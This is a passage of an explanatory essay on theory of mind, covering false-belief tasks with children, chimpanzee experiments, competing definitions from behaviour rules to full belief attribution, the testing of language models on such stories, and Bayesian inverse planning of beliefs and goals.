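# Theory of mind in AI systems: what representing another agent's beliefs and intentions requires, and whether it needs a self

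## What theory of mind is and how it is tested

Theory of mind is the ability to predict or explain behaviour by representing an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose Ben takes an umbrella as he leaves for work. An observer can explain this by a desire (he wants to stay dry), a belief (he thinks it is raining) and an intention (he means to walk to the station under the umbrella). An intention is a course of action that someone has settled on, whereas a person can desire a state of affairs without ever trying to bring it about. Ben's belief guides him whether or not it is true. If the rain stopped ten minutes ago and he has not looked outside, he will still take the umbrella, but an observer who considers only the weather will expect him to leave it at home. Rakoczy (2022), in a review of research on young children, calls this kind of reasoning belief–desire psychology.

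### Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he attributes mental states to himself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. They meant "theory" in the sense that a speaker has a theory of grammar, which few speakers could write down.

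Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had been taking part in laboratory tests for a decade. They filmed a man in a cage like hers trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars, sometimes with a box in the way. In one film, the box was loaded with cement blocks. A trainer played Sarah a film, froze the last five seconds, gave her two photographs and left the room so that he could not give the answer away. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks. A second series tested problems that did not involve food. She chose a picture of a key for an actor locked in a cage, and a picture of a burning wick for an actor shivering beside a dead heater.

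Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah credited the actor with a purpose (he wants the bananas) and with knowledge (he knows how to get them). They also considered other explanations. She could not have just matched objects in the film to objects in the photograph, since the first four films and their solutions all contained the same objects, and a key looks nothing like a man struggling to get out of a cage. She might have completed familiar sequences of events out of habit, which they conceded the first experiment could not rule out. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there. To test that idea, they used two actors, a trainer Sarah liked and an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection. She chose the good outcome on eight of eight trials for the trainer and on two of eight for the acquaintance, for whom she preferred mishaps such as lying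 on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him. Her choices therefore depended on who the actor was, but they could reflect what she wanted to happen to him rather than a prediction of what he would do.

The evidence that Sarah tracked knowledge, as distinct from purpose, was even weaker. She watched films of a woman and a four-year-old girl facing the same six tasks and chose the correct solution five times out of six for each, with no sign that she expected less of the child. Premack and Woodruff remembered only afterward that children of four and a half can do all six tasks, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference.

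Several commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), pointed out a deeper problem. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains it with an example. A knows that there is chocolate in a basket and watches B search for food. A can predict that B will look in the basket from the chocolate's location alone, without considering B's beliefs. Sarah's films have the same problem, because the solution that the actor supposedly had in mind was also the one that would work. The commentators argued that, for convincing evidence, A must predict what B will do from a false belief of B's, because that prediction differs from the one A would make from the facts alone.

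Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) recall that Dennett looked for a more natural sign that children understand false beliefs than their answers to questions, and found one in a puppet show. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside. The children know she isn't, and they squeal with delight because he is about to find out. A child who kept track of where Judy was, but not of where Punch thought she was, would have little reason to squeal.

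### A false-belief task, step by step

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into an experiment for children. In their classic story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, reworked the story for two dolls, Sally and Anne, and most later work treats their version as standard. The child watches the following events.

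| What happens | Where the marble is | What Sally sees | Where Sally believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts her marble in her basket | Basket | The marble going in | Basket |
| Sally leaves | Basket | Nothing further | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble to her own box | Box | Nothing, because she is away | Basket |
| Sally comes back | Box | The basket and the box, but not the marble | Basket |

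The experimenter then asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" She will look in the basket, because she wants the marble, believes it is there, and has seen nothing to change that belief.

A child cannot get this answer from the marble's actual location, which is the box. If Anne had not moved the marble, the second and fourth columns of the table would match in every row. A child who ignored what Sally thought and pointed to the marble would then give the same answer as a child who worked out what Sally thought, and the experimenter could not tell them apart.

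The experimenter asks two more questions to rule out other reasons for a wrong answer. "Where is the marble really?" checks that the child noticed the move, and "Where was the marble in the beginning?" checks that the child remembers the first hiding place. All 61 children answered both correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 typically developing children, whose average age was four years and five months, were right on both trials, as were 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 were wrong on both. On the second trial the experimenter hid the marble in his own pocket, and the children who failed pointed there, again giving the marble's true location instead of where Sally believed it was.

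A child could also correctly answer "basket" without thinking about what Sally believes, by applying the rule "people look for things where they left them". Wimmer and Perner included a follow-up to the question about where the boy would search. In it, he wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. A boy who is wrong about the location will send his friend to the empty hiding place and, when he tries to lie, send his rival to where the object really is. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this right 85% of the time, according to the paper's abstract, as reproduced in *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits. The rule about where people look is not enough by itself to predict what a mistaken liar will tell his rival. The children seem to have combined the boy's belief with his intention,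 which is closer to what the definition requires.

### The age at which children pass

In Wimmer and Perner's experiment, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Later versions are easier, and most children now pass at around four. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies to see whether the change with age was real or resulted from how experimenters asked the question. With two hiding places, a child who guesses is right half the time. The youngest children did worse than that because they kept naming the object's true location, while older preschoolers did better. The pattern held across countries and changes to the task, such as presenting the move as a trick on the absent character.

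In another common test, a child opens a crayon box, finds sweets in it, and says what someone who has never looked inside will think it contains. Sobel reports in two newer meta-analyses of this task that performance improves between the ages of three and four.

Children begin to understand other minds before that point. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes gradual progress from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs. Rakoczy dates the first stage to about nine months, when infants start to follow what other people can see and what they are trying to do. Some researchers have claimed that infants also grasp false beliefs if the test requires no speech. *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?*, a Simply Psychology overview updated in October 2026, notes that large replications found the effects behind this claim weak and inconsistent.

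Researchers disagree about why three-year-olds fail. Wellman and colleagues think they lack the concept of a false belief. They understand that Maxi wants his chocolate, but not that he has beliefs about the world that can be wrong. Bloom and German attribute more of the failure to the demands of the task. A child has to follow a story with two characters, remember two locations, and set aside the location she knows is correct in favour of one that is out of date. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel test that involves no false beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. Older autistic children pass this test but fail the Sally and Anne task, so the same wrong answer can have different causes in different children. Wellman and colleagues can reply that simplifying the task raises scores without removing the improvement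 with age. Even so, the photograph result is a good reason for caution about what a failure means. Bloom and German conclude that passing a false-belief task is good evidence that a child or an animal understands minds, but that failing one is only weak evidence of the opposite.

### Orders of belief

Sally's belief is about a marble, but people also have beliefs about other people's beliefs, and researchers count the layers. "Ben thinks it is raining" describes a first-order belief. Suppose his wife Ann, who has seen the sky clear, watches him reach for the umbrella and concludes that he has not noticed. "Ann thinks that Ben thinks it is raining" describes a second-order belief, which can also be false. Ben may have looked out of the window while Ann was in another room, and he may be taking the umbrella only to return it to a colleague. To predict that Ann will call out "You won't need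 that!", an onlooker has to distinguish the weather, what Ben thinks about the weather, and what Ann thinks Ben thinks.

According to Simply Psychology, children manage second-order reasoning at around six or seven, about two years after they pass the simpler task. There is no logical limit to how many layers can be added, and Ben could wonder whether Ann thinks that he thinks it is raining. In practice, people soon lose track. Premack and Woodruff judged that about four layers are enough to make people uncomfortable.

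### Language models as test cases

Researchers now test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with stories like Sally's. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how these programs work. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then mix information from the earlier text into each list, so the numbers for "bat" change if "baseball" came before it. From these numbers, the program calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It chooses one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

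A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it computes its output. Training sets them, mainly by adjusting them until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, and afterwards by tuning the model towards answers that people prefer. Conversations do not ordinarily change the weights. Information specific to a conversation is in the model's context window, the text available to it when it produces an answer. When asked where Sally will look, a model can therefore draw on both what it learned in training and the story in its context window.

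A language model produces each token in a single pass, which is one run of its calculation on the text so far. If the model must reply "basket" or "box" straight away, any tracking of Sally's belief has to happen within that pass, in numbers that no one can read as sentences. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a text for their own use, before they answer or act. The trace might include the sentence "Sally was away when Anne moved the marble", and every later pass can use that sentence as it uses the story.

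Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, even with the same person, unless something stores it. A developer can have software save notes and insert them into later context windows, or can train the model further on the transcript.

Researchers disagree about whether a correct answer from a language model is as informative as one from a child, partly because the published tasks were probably in the models' training data. But models are useful test cases alongside apes and children because they combine abilities in unfamiliar ways. For instance, they have a great deal of general knowledge about people but no memory of having met any.

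To predict what Sally will do, a system may need the concept of a belief as something that can be true or false, or it may need only a record of what she has and has not seen. Premack and Woodruff's definition mentions imputing mental states both to oneself and to others. It leaves open whether a creature or a program could impute them to others without imputing them to itself, or without having a self in any other sense.

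## The least a system must represent to have a theory of mind

Researchers disagree about whether a record of what Sally has and has not seen is enough for theory of mind. Their proposed definitions differ in what an animal or machine must represent about others. Much of the argument has been about chimpanzees, which cannot explain their answers, and one set of experiments is a useful test case for every definition.

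### Chimpanzees competing for hidden food

Chimpanzees did poorly in early tests of whether they understand seeing, begging as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from someone who could see them. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suspected that the tests were at fault. Chimpanzees usually compete for food that one animal can keep for itself, so they may not understand a human who offers to share it. *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) had already found that in contests over food, low-ranking chimpanzees go for food that only they can see. The 2001 experiments tested whether they also keep track of what a rival saw a minute ago.

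A low-ranking chimpanzee (the subordinate) and a higher-ranking one (the dominant) waited on either side of a middle cage containing two cloth bags. The subordinate watched an experimenter put a piece of fruit on her side of one bag, where the bag hid it from the dominant. In the uninformed condition, the dominant's door was shut while the fruit was placed. In the misinformed condition, the dominant watched the fruit go behind one bag, then her door closed and the experimenter moved the fruit behind the other. Each condition had a control in which the dominant watched everything. The dominant's door then stayed closed until the subordinate touched the floor of the middle cage. This head start meant the subordinate had to choose before she could see what the dominant would do.

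In each comparison, eight of the nine subordinates got more fruit when the dominant had not seen where it ended up, and the ninth scored the same in both conditions. In some control trials, subordinates stayed in their own cages for the full thirty seconds. The subordinates' scores did not change over four sessions, which suggests that they did not learn during the experiment. Hare and colleagues also considered whether a dominant who watches food being hidden simply intimidates the subordinate. That could explain the result in the uninformed condition, but not in the misinformed condition, because the dominant watched the first hiding in both that condition and its control.

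In a second experiment, the dominant watched the hiding, and the experimenters swapped her for another dominant who had not. Subordinates got more fruit when competing with the newcomer, so they must have kept track of which rival had been watching. In the third experiment, the experimenter hid two pieces of fruit, and the dominant knew the location of only one. The subordinates showed no significant preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the changed competition, since there was now food behind both bags and a subordinate could not pick an empty one. But an animal that knew which piece her rival had seen would still have had a reason to take the other, so the subordinates' failure to prefer it is some evidence against the richer accounts of what the chimpanzees understood.

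### Behaviour rules

The least demanding account is that the chimpanzees followed behaviour rules. A system follows behaviour rules if it predicts what another animal will do from observable cues, such as where that animal is facing, without representing any mental state. Butterfill, in *From behaviour reading to (minimal) theory of mind*, defines the underlying skill as dividing a stream of movement into chunks and learning which chunks go together. The rules can be quite general. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, think that chimpanzees group many different movements into categories such as "threat display" and learn what tends to follow each category.

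Povinelli and Vonk argue that experiments like Hare's cannot show more than this. Suppose a subordinate reasons that the dominant saw the fruit, therefore knows where it is, and therefore will go for it. To reach the first step, she must notice that the dominant was present and facing the fruit. But once she has noticed that, she could skip the steps about seeing and knowing, predict that the dominant will go for the fruit, and behave in the same way. Swapping the dominants does not rule this out, because the subordinate can remember that one was facing the fruit and the other was not there. Povinelli and Vonk conclude that adding controls will never settle the question, since any cue a chimpanzee can use to work out what a rival has seen can also be part of a rule about what the rival will do. Penn and Povinelli (2007) extended this scepticism to other animals in *On the lack of evidence*.

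A very simple machine could follow such a rule. A thermostat with a face detector in place of its temperature sensor could turn on a red lamp if the dominant is facing the fruit when the experimenter puts it down, and a green lamp if not. A chimpanzee that stayed put when the lamp was red and went for the fruit when it was green would behave much as the subordinates did with uninformed dominants. The device would have to reset whenever the fruit moved to handle the misinformed condition, and it would need a separate switch for each dominant to handle the swap. It would then fit the results of the first two experiments, although few people would say that it understands seeing.

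This shows that the experiments do not prove that chimpanzees attribute mental states, but it does not show that they use rules instead. In the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* on the philosophy blog Brains, the philosopher Cameron Buckner complains that defenders of behaviour rules can make up a new rule to fit almost any result, a point he credits to Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers. Call and Tomasello (2008) add that a rule learned in one situation helps only in similar ones, whereas an animal that works out what another is trying to do can also predict the other's behaviour in new situations. The subordinates adjusted straight away the first time they faced a swapped rival. Povinelli and Vonk can reply that a sufficiently abstract rule would also carry over. They propose a different kind of test, in which an animal must use its own experience of an unfamiliar object to work out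 what someone else can see.

### Minimal theory of mind

In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly think there is a middle position between behaviour rules and a concept of belief. Their analogy is a woman who has never heard of toxins but can avoid a lot of bad food by rejecting anything that smells foul. She tracks toxicity, within limits, by representing odour. They ask whether beliefs can be tracked in the same way, by representing something other than belief.

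Adults seem to track other people's beliefs automatically in some situations but not in others. In one study, people took longer to say where a ball was if an onlooker had a false belief about it, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to the task. This suggests that they tracked the onlooker's belief automatically. In other studies, people were slower to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than a matching question about the facts, which suggests that they had not already worked out the belief. Beliefs can be about almost anything, including other beliefs, and they affect one another in ways that nobody can fully list, so representing them should take effort. If people sometimes track beliefs without effort, they may be representing something simpler.

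Butterfill and Apperly build up this simpler theory in four principles, each of which adds something to what an observer can predict.

1. **Goal-directed action.** Bodily movements form units directed to goals. A goal is the outcome that the movements occur in order to bring about. An observer can link a chimpanzee's reaching to the outcome of getting a banana without attributing an intention to the chimpanzee.
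2. **Encountering.** An agent encounters an object when it is in her field, which roughly means that it is close enough, well enough lit and not behind a barrier. She cannot direct an action at a particular object unless she has encountered it.
3. **Registration as a condition of success.** An agent registers an object at a location if she most recently encountered it there. The registration is correct if the object is still there. Her action on the object will succeed only if she registers it correctly.
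4. **Registration as a cause of action.** When an agent acts on an object, she acts as if it were in the location where she registers it.

These principles have exceptions. A person can find lost keys by luck, without registering them correctly. Butterfill and Apperly claim only that an observer who relied on the principles would make useful predictions in a range of everyday situations.

The uninformed condition in the chimpanzee experiment requires only the principle about encountering. The dominant has not encountered the fruit, so the subordinate can expect her not to go after it. This principle cannot explain the misinformed condition, in which the dominant did encounter the fruit before it moved. There the subordinate needs to understand that the dominant will fail because she registers the fruit behind the wrong bag. The subordinate does not need the fourth principle, since she can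 expect the dominant to fail without predicting where the dominant will search.

Predicting where Sally will search does require the fourth principle. Sally last encountered the marble in the basket, so she registers it there and will act as if it were there. An observer who makes this prediction has represented Sally, the marble, the basket and a relation between them, but not a belief. Butterfill lists Wimmer and Perner's original story about Maxi and his chocolate among the tasks that someone could pass this way. If he is right, the basic form of the test that most researchers treat as the standard for theory of mind does not require a concept of belief.

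### False beliefs about location and about identity

Butterfill and Apperly distinguish registration from belief by a limit that only registration has. In their example, Mitch has seen Charly in Baltimore but does not know that she is also called Samantha. An observer, Lucky, knows that Charly and Samantha are the same woman, and can represent registrations but not beliefs.

Suppose first that Charly leaves for Chicago without telling Mitch, who then goes to look for her. Lucky has stored the fact that Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore, so she correctly predicts that he will look there.

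Now suppose that Charly stays in Baltimore and Mitch wants to find Samantha. He believes that Charly is in Baltimore but has no such belief about Samantha, so he keeps searching other cities. Lucky cannot make sense of this, because registration is a relation between Mitch, a woman and a place, and it holds whatever anyone calls the woman. Charly and Samantha are the same woman, so if Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, just as standing to the left of Charly means standing to the left of Samantha. Lucky therefore predicts that he will go straight to Baltimore. An observer with the concept of belief would not make this mistake, because she could represent how Mitch thinks of the woman as well as which woman he is thinking of.

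The theory therefore predicts that an animal or infant using only registrations will track false beliefs about location but not about identity. Butterfill and Apperly designed a test for infants with a puppet that looks like a different character from each side. The infant learns there is only one puppet. An adult across the table sees the two sides at different times and so has reason to think there are two puppets. After the puppet leaves, the adult reaches behind a screen as though a second puppet were still there. An infant who understands the adult's mistake should not be surprised.

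In *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, Zawidzki doubts that this would work. The infant might think of the two sides as two objects stuck together, and expect the adult to reach because the adult has not registered that they always move together. The infant would then pass without attributing a belief about identity. Zawidzki suspects that every nonverbal test has this problem, because nobody knows how an infant divides what it sees into objects.

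Some evidence for the predicted limit comes from older children, who can answer questions. In the symposium on Brains, Butterfill points to experiments by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues in which younger children failed to track false beliefs about identity. They might have failed because they did not understand identity at all, but he cites separate work suggesting that fourteen-month-old infants already understand enough about it. He thinks this is enough to take the theory seriously but does not claim that it is conclusive.

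### Objections to the middle position

Spaulding argues, in *Commentary on “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”*, that minimal theory of mind is too close to behaviour rules. The rule "people look for objects where they last left them" relates a person, an object and a place, and so does registration. Someone who believed that infants and animals use only behaviour rules could accept all of Butterfill and Apperly's principles without contradiction.

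The face-detecting thermostat makes the objection harder to dismiss. Once it has a separate switch for each dominant and resets when the fruit moves, it holds something much like a registration. But it lacks generality, because each switch only controls a lamp. An observer with minimal theory of mind can use the same registration to predict any goal-directed action on the fruit. She can also infer from a stranger's walking straight to the right bag that the stranger registers the fruit there. A device that could do all of this would satisfy the definition, even if its record of registrations were an ordinary table in a computer's memory.

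Butterfill and Apperly answered their critics in *Replies to Three Commentaries* (2013). As Butterfill summarises the answer on Brains, registration is an intervening variable, caused by encounters and causing actions but distinct from both. Zawidzki objected that many things between a cause and an action are not mental, and Butterfill agreed. For example, something an animal has swallowed can explain its later behaviour, but an observer who tracks that is not attributing a mind. Butterfill withdrew the claim that intervening variables are enough for theory of mind. He now says only that registration resembles familiar mental states in the ways that matter to this research, and he is agnostic about where the line between mental and non-mental is. He also withdrew the paper's statement that registrations are not representations, because registrations can be correct or incorrect.

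There is also experimental evidence against the view that people use only behaviour rules. In one experiment, adults counted the discs they could see on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower and made more mistakes when a figure in the room could see a different number of discs. If they had represented only the figure's behaviour, it is not clear why the figure would have interfered with their counting. Buckner replied that a figure facing one wall might simply draw attention to that wall. The experiment's defenders pointed to a later experiment that replaced the figure with a stick, yellow on one side. Participants had practised counting the discs on the yellow side, but the stick did not interfere with their counting. That is fairly good evidence that the figure's perspective mattered, though only for adults, whose ability to represent perspectives is not in dispute.

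Carruthers criticizes the theory from the opposite direction, arguing in *Two Systems for Mindreading?* (2016) that infants and adults use a single system for attributing beliefs. He holds that performance varies with how much memory and attention a task requires, so young children who fail an identity task may have the concept of belief but be unable to use it there. Zawidzki raises the same possibility and notes that both accounts predict gradual improvement as children get older. In response, Butterfill proposes comparing tasks that are equally demanding but differ in whether they involve belief. If children fail only the task that involves belief, limits on memory and attention are a poor explanation. This is a reasonable test, but it works much better with children than with chimpanzees, which cannot be asked matching questions.

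### Knowledge without false belief

Minimal theory of mind can predict mistakes without using the concept of belief. Phillips and Norby (2021), in *Factive Theory of Mind*, defend a definition that leaves out mistakes but keeps a mental state, knowledge. Knowledge is factive, which means that nobody can know something untrue. They argue that theory of mind essentially requires the observer to track how another agent understands the world and to keep that separate from her own understanding. Two agents can differ through false beliefs, but an agent can also know something that the observer does not.

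Suppose Anne hides the marble in one of two boxes while Sally watches and Ben stands behind a screen. Ben can expect Sally to go straight to the right box, even though he doesn't know which one it is. He represents Sally as knowing something he doesn't, and neither of them is wrong about anything. Phillips and Norby recommend testing for this ability with tasks in which the observer and the agent know different things.

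This definition and Butterfill and Apperly's cannot simply be ranked from less to more demanding. In the original Sally and Anne story, an observer who tracks only knowledge can work out that Sally does not know where the marble is, but not that she will look in the basket, since an ignorant person might look anywhere. An observer who tracks registrations would correctly predict where Sally will look. But the observer who tracks knowledge attributes a recognised mental state, whereas Butterfill says only that registration is something like one.

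Knowledge tracking accounts well for the chimpanzees' choices. Neither the uninformed nor the misinformed dominant knows where the fruit is, and subordinates took advantage of both. If the subordinates had also predicted mistakes, they might have been bolder with misinformed dominants, who should head for the wrong bag, than with uninformed ones, who might guess right. Open University course material notes that the chimpanzees did not distinguish between the two, and concludes that the results show an understanding of ignorance but not of false belief. Call and Tomasello, quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, similarly think that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably do not understand that others can act on false beliefs.

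Later evidence has made that second judgement less secure. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, describes a study by Krupenye and colleagues that tracked the eyes of great apes as they watched a person search for an object. The apes looked first where the person falsely believed the object to be. Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, acknowledge that the apes could have relied on a rule that agents search where they last saw something. The apes could equally have relied on registration. The infant studies that inspired this method are also in doubt. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) consider it very much an open question whether infants have a rich theory of mind.

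### Beliefs that can be false and that cause action

The most demanding definition requires the observer to represent beliefs as beliefs. *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) gives a strict version, in which an animal has a theory of mind if it has concepts such as "believe", "know", "want" and "see" and uses them to predict and explain behaviour. It must treat mental states as causes of behaviour, distinct from the behaviour itself. In Heyes's example, a chimpanzee called Al judges that Bert can see a predator because it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing is in the way. Al treats these facts as evidence that Bert sees the predator, but does not equate seeing with having open eyes in daylight.

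On this definition, a belief can be false, and it produces an action only in combination with a desire. If Ben wanted to get wet, his belief that it is raining might lead him to leave the umbrella behind. An observer must therefore be able to combine any belief with any desire. Some researchers turn this definition into a calculation of probabilities, and others use it to check whether a language model's predictions are consistent with each other. The definition handles the cases that the weaker definitions cannot, such as Mitch's search for Samantha and the mistaken liar who sends his rival to the real hiding place.

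None of Hare's experiments required a subordinate chimpanzee to combine a rival's belief with different desires, because the dominant always wanted the fruit. The subordinate could also succeed without any chimpanzee mistaking one piece of fruit for another.

A participant in the Brains symposium asked whether a robot could meet the definition, reasoning that people know exactly how a robot works and should be able to classify it if the definitions are any good. The reply was that full belief reasoning is hard to build because there is no limit to the information that might bear on what someone believes. An engineer has to simplify, and the simplifications will cause characteristic errors, much as registration causes errors about identity. A researcher can look for those errors without settling what words like "understanding" mean when applied to a robot.

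### What a valid test must rule out

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, propose two criteria for a test of theory of mind. The mentalizing criterion is that people can pass only by representing a mental state, not by using a simpler process. The nonmerging criterion is that they must also keep the other person's mental state separate from their own. A test in which people pick the right emotion for a photograph of someone's eyes does badly on both. They might pass just by recognising expressions, and nothing in the test requires them to distinguish their own mental state from that of the person in the photograph.

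Hare's experiments do better on the nonmerging criterion. The subordinate always knew where the fruit was, and if she had assumed that her rival knew too, she would have behaved the same way in every condition. Whether the experiments meet the mentalizing criterion is disputed, because Povinelli and Vonk object that a simpler process would be enough to explain the behavior. The Sally and Anne task also separates the child's knowledge from Sally's belief. Whether it meets the mentalizing criterion depends on whether registration counts as a mental state, so using the criteria still requires a decision about the definition.

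The appropriate test also depends on the definition. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* makes this point about the false-belief task, which tests whether an animal understands belief, a more advanced state than seeing. An animal could fail the task and still understand that others see things.

### The intentional stance

Dennett rejects the assumption, shared by all of these definitions, that a system must have something specific inside it to count as having beliefs. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a strategy for prediction in which the observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts what it does, and that there is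 nothing more to having them.

He accepts that this applies to a thermostat, which one can describe as believing that the room is too cold and wanting it warmer. The description adds little, because a simple mechanical account predicts the thermostat just as well. Its "beliefs" are also barely about rooms, since the same device could regulate a tank of water without any internal change. As a system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer interpretations fit it, and it becomes harder to replace talk of beliefs with a mechanical account.

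Dennett's view of what it takes to have beliefs also applies to theory of mind, because attributing a belief to someone is itself having a belief. On his view, a chimpanzee has beliefs about what her rival knows if attributing them to her predicts her behaviour better than attributing only beliefs about fruit and about which way other chimpanzees are facing. Povinelli and Vonk argue that the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every experiment of Hare's type, and conclude that the experiments leave open a real question about which is correct. On Dennett's view, if the two descriptions made the same predictions in every possible situation, there would be no further fact about which was correct.

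One test of this view is Butterfill and Apperly's imagined demon, which knows everyone's entire history of behaviour and every regularity in it, and can calculate without limit. It could predict what people will do without any theory of mind. If prediction were all that mattered, it is hard to see what the demon would be missing. Dennett discusses a similar case, in which Martians predict human beings purely from physics, and says that they would miss a real pattern. They could calculate every movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but would not see that many different movements would have placed the same order. Likewise, the demon would predict every action perfectly without knowing what the actions had in common.

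This is a good reply, but it implies that how a system predicts matters as well as how often it is right. The practical test for an animal or a machine is then whether it treats different situations alike, including new ones, when the other agent's state of mind is the same. A system with a separate switch for each situation would fail this test. A system that keeps a record of registrations would pass it for the locations of objects, and one with a concept of belief would also pass it for mistakes about identity.

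| Account | What it demands of the system | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules | Representing cues such as posture and gaze, and what usually follows them | Situations that no rule covers |
| Minimal theory of mind | Representing the goals of actions, and where each agent registers each object | False beliefs about identity |
| Knowledge tracking | Representing what another agent knows, separately from what the system knows | Where a mistaken agent will search |
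| Full attribution of belief | Representing beliefs that can be false and that combine with desires to cause action | Heavy demands on memory and attention |
| Intentional stance | No particular internal representation, as long as treating the system as an attributor of beliefs reliably predicts what it does | Does not settle how the system makes its predictions |

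## How beliefs and goals are inferred from behaviour

An observer who knows what Ben wants and believes can predict that he will take his umbrella. More often, she sees him take it and has to infer what he wants and believes. Inverse planning makes this inference using probabilities. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains the name by noting that planning produces a plan from a goal, while inverse planning infers the goal from the plan. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand each other's actions.

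### Inverse planning

The method applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the posterior, the probability of a particular combination of belief and goal once the observer has seen the actions. P(belief, goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to that combination beforehand. It depends partly on what the agent could see, since someone who watched the key go into a drawer probably believes it is there. P(actions | belief, goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that belief and goal would act this way. It comes from a planner, a procedure that works out what such an agent would do.

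Suppose Ben opens a drawer, and the observer can think of three explanations.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance that he would open the drawer | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants the key and thinks it is in the drawer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| He wants the key and thinks it is in his bag | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| He wants the scissors, which he knows are in the drawer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

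The products sum to 0.58, and dividing each by 0.58 gives posteriors that sum to one. The observer started 80% sure that Ben wanted the key and is now 69% sure, because half of that 80% came from a possibility in which he would probably have gone to his bag.

The example also shows why belief and desire must be inferred together. Suppose the key is really in the bag, and the observer assumes that Ben knows this. She then cannot consider that he wants the key and is looking in the wrong place. Only the products 0.04 and 0.18 remain, so she concludes with 82% confidence that he wants the scissors. She is wrong about his desire because she left out a possible belief. Knowing his desire would also change what she infers about his belief. If Ben had said that he was looking for the key, she could rule out the scissors, and the probability that he thinks the key is in the drawer would rise from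 0.62 to 0.90.

The planner's probabilities usually come from assuming that people tend to choose the best action but sometimes do not. A common version makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × expected utility). Expected utility is how good the agent should expect the result to be, given his beliefs, minus the effort and other downsides of getting it. β controls how reliably he picks the best option. If Ben can open only the drawer or the bag, the odds of 9 to 1 in the table mean that β times the difference in expected utility is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. If β were zero, he would be equally likely to open either one, whatever he wanted, and the observer would learn nothing from watching him. If β were doubled, the odds would become 81 to 1. She would then almost rule out that he opened the drawer while thinking the key was in his bag, and would be badly wrong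 if he were absent-minded.

After each action, the posteriors become the priors for interpreting the next. If Ben pushes the scissors aside and keeps searching, the observer can stop considering the scissors as his goal.

### The food-truck experiments

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's judgements match this calculation. In its main story, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one.

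Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot. That truck is nowhere in the scene, so an observer who looked only for the object he was moving towards would miss his goal.

The model breaks the calculation into more steps than the drawer example:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

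The percept is what the student can see from where he stands, which the model computes from his line of sight. His new belief is his old belief updated with that percept. For example, when he rounds the building, he stops believing that the Mexican truck might be behind it. The action is the step he then takes, and each step carries a small penalty. His desires stay fixed throughout the story.

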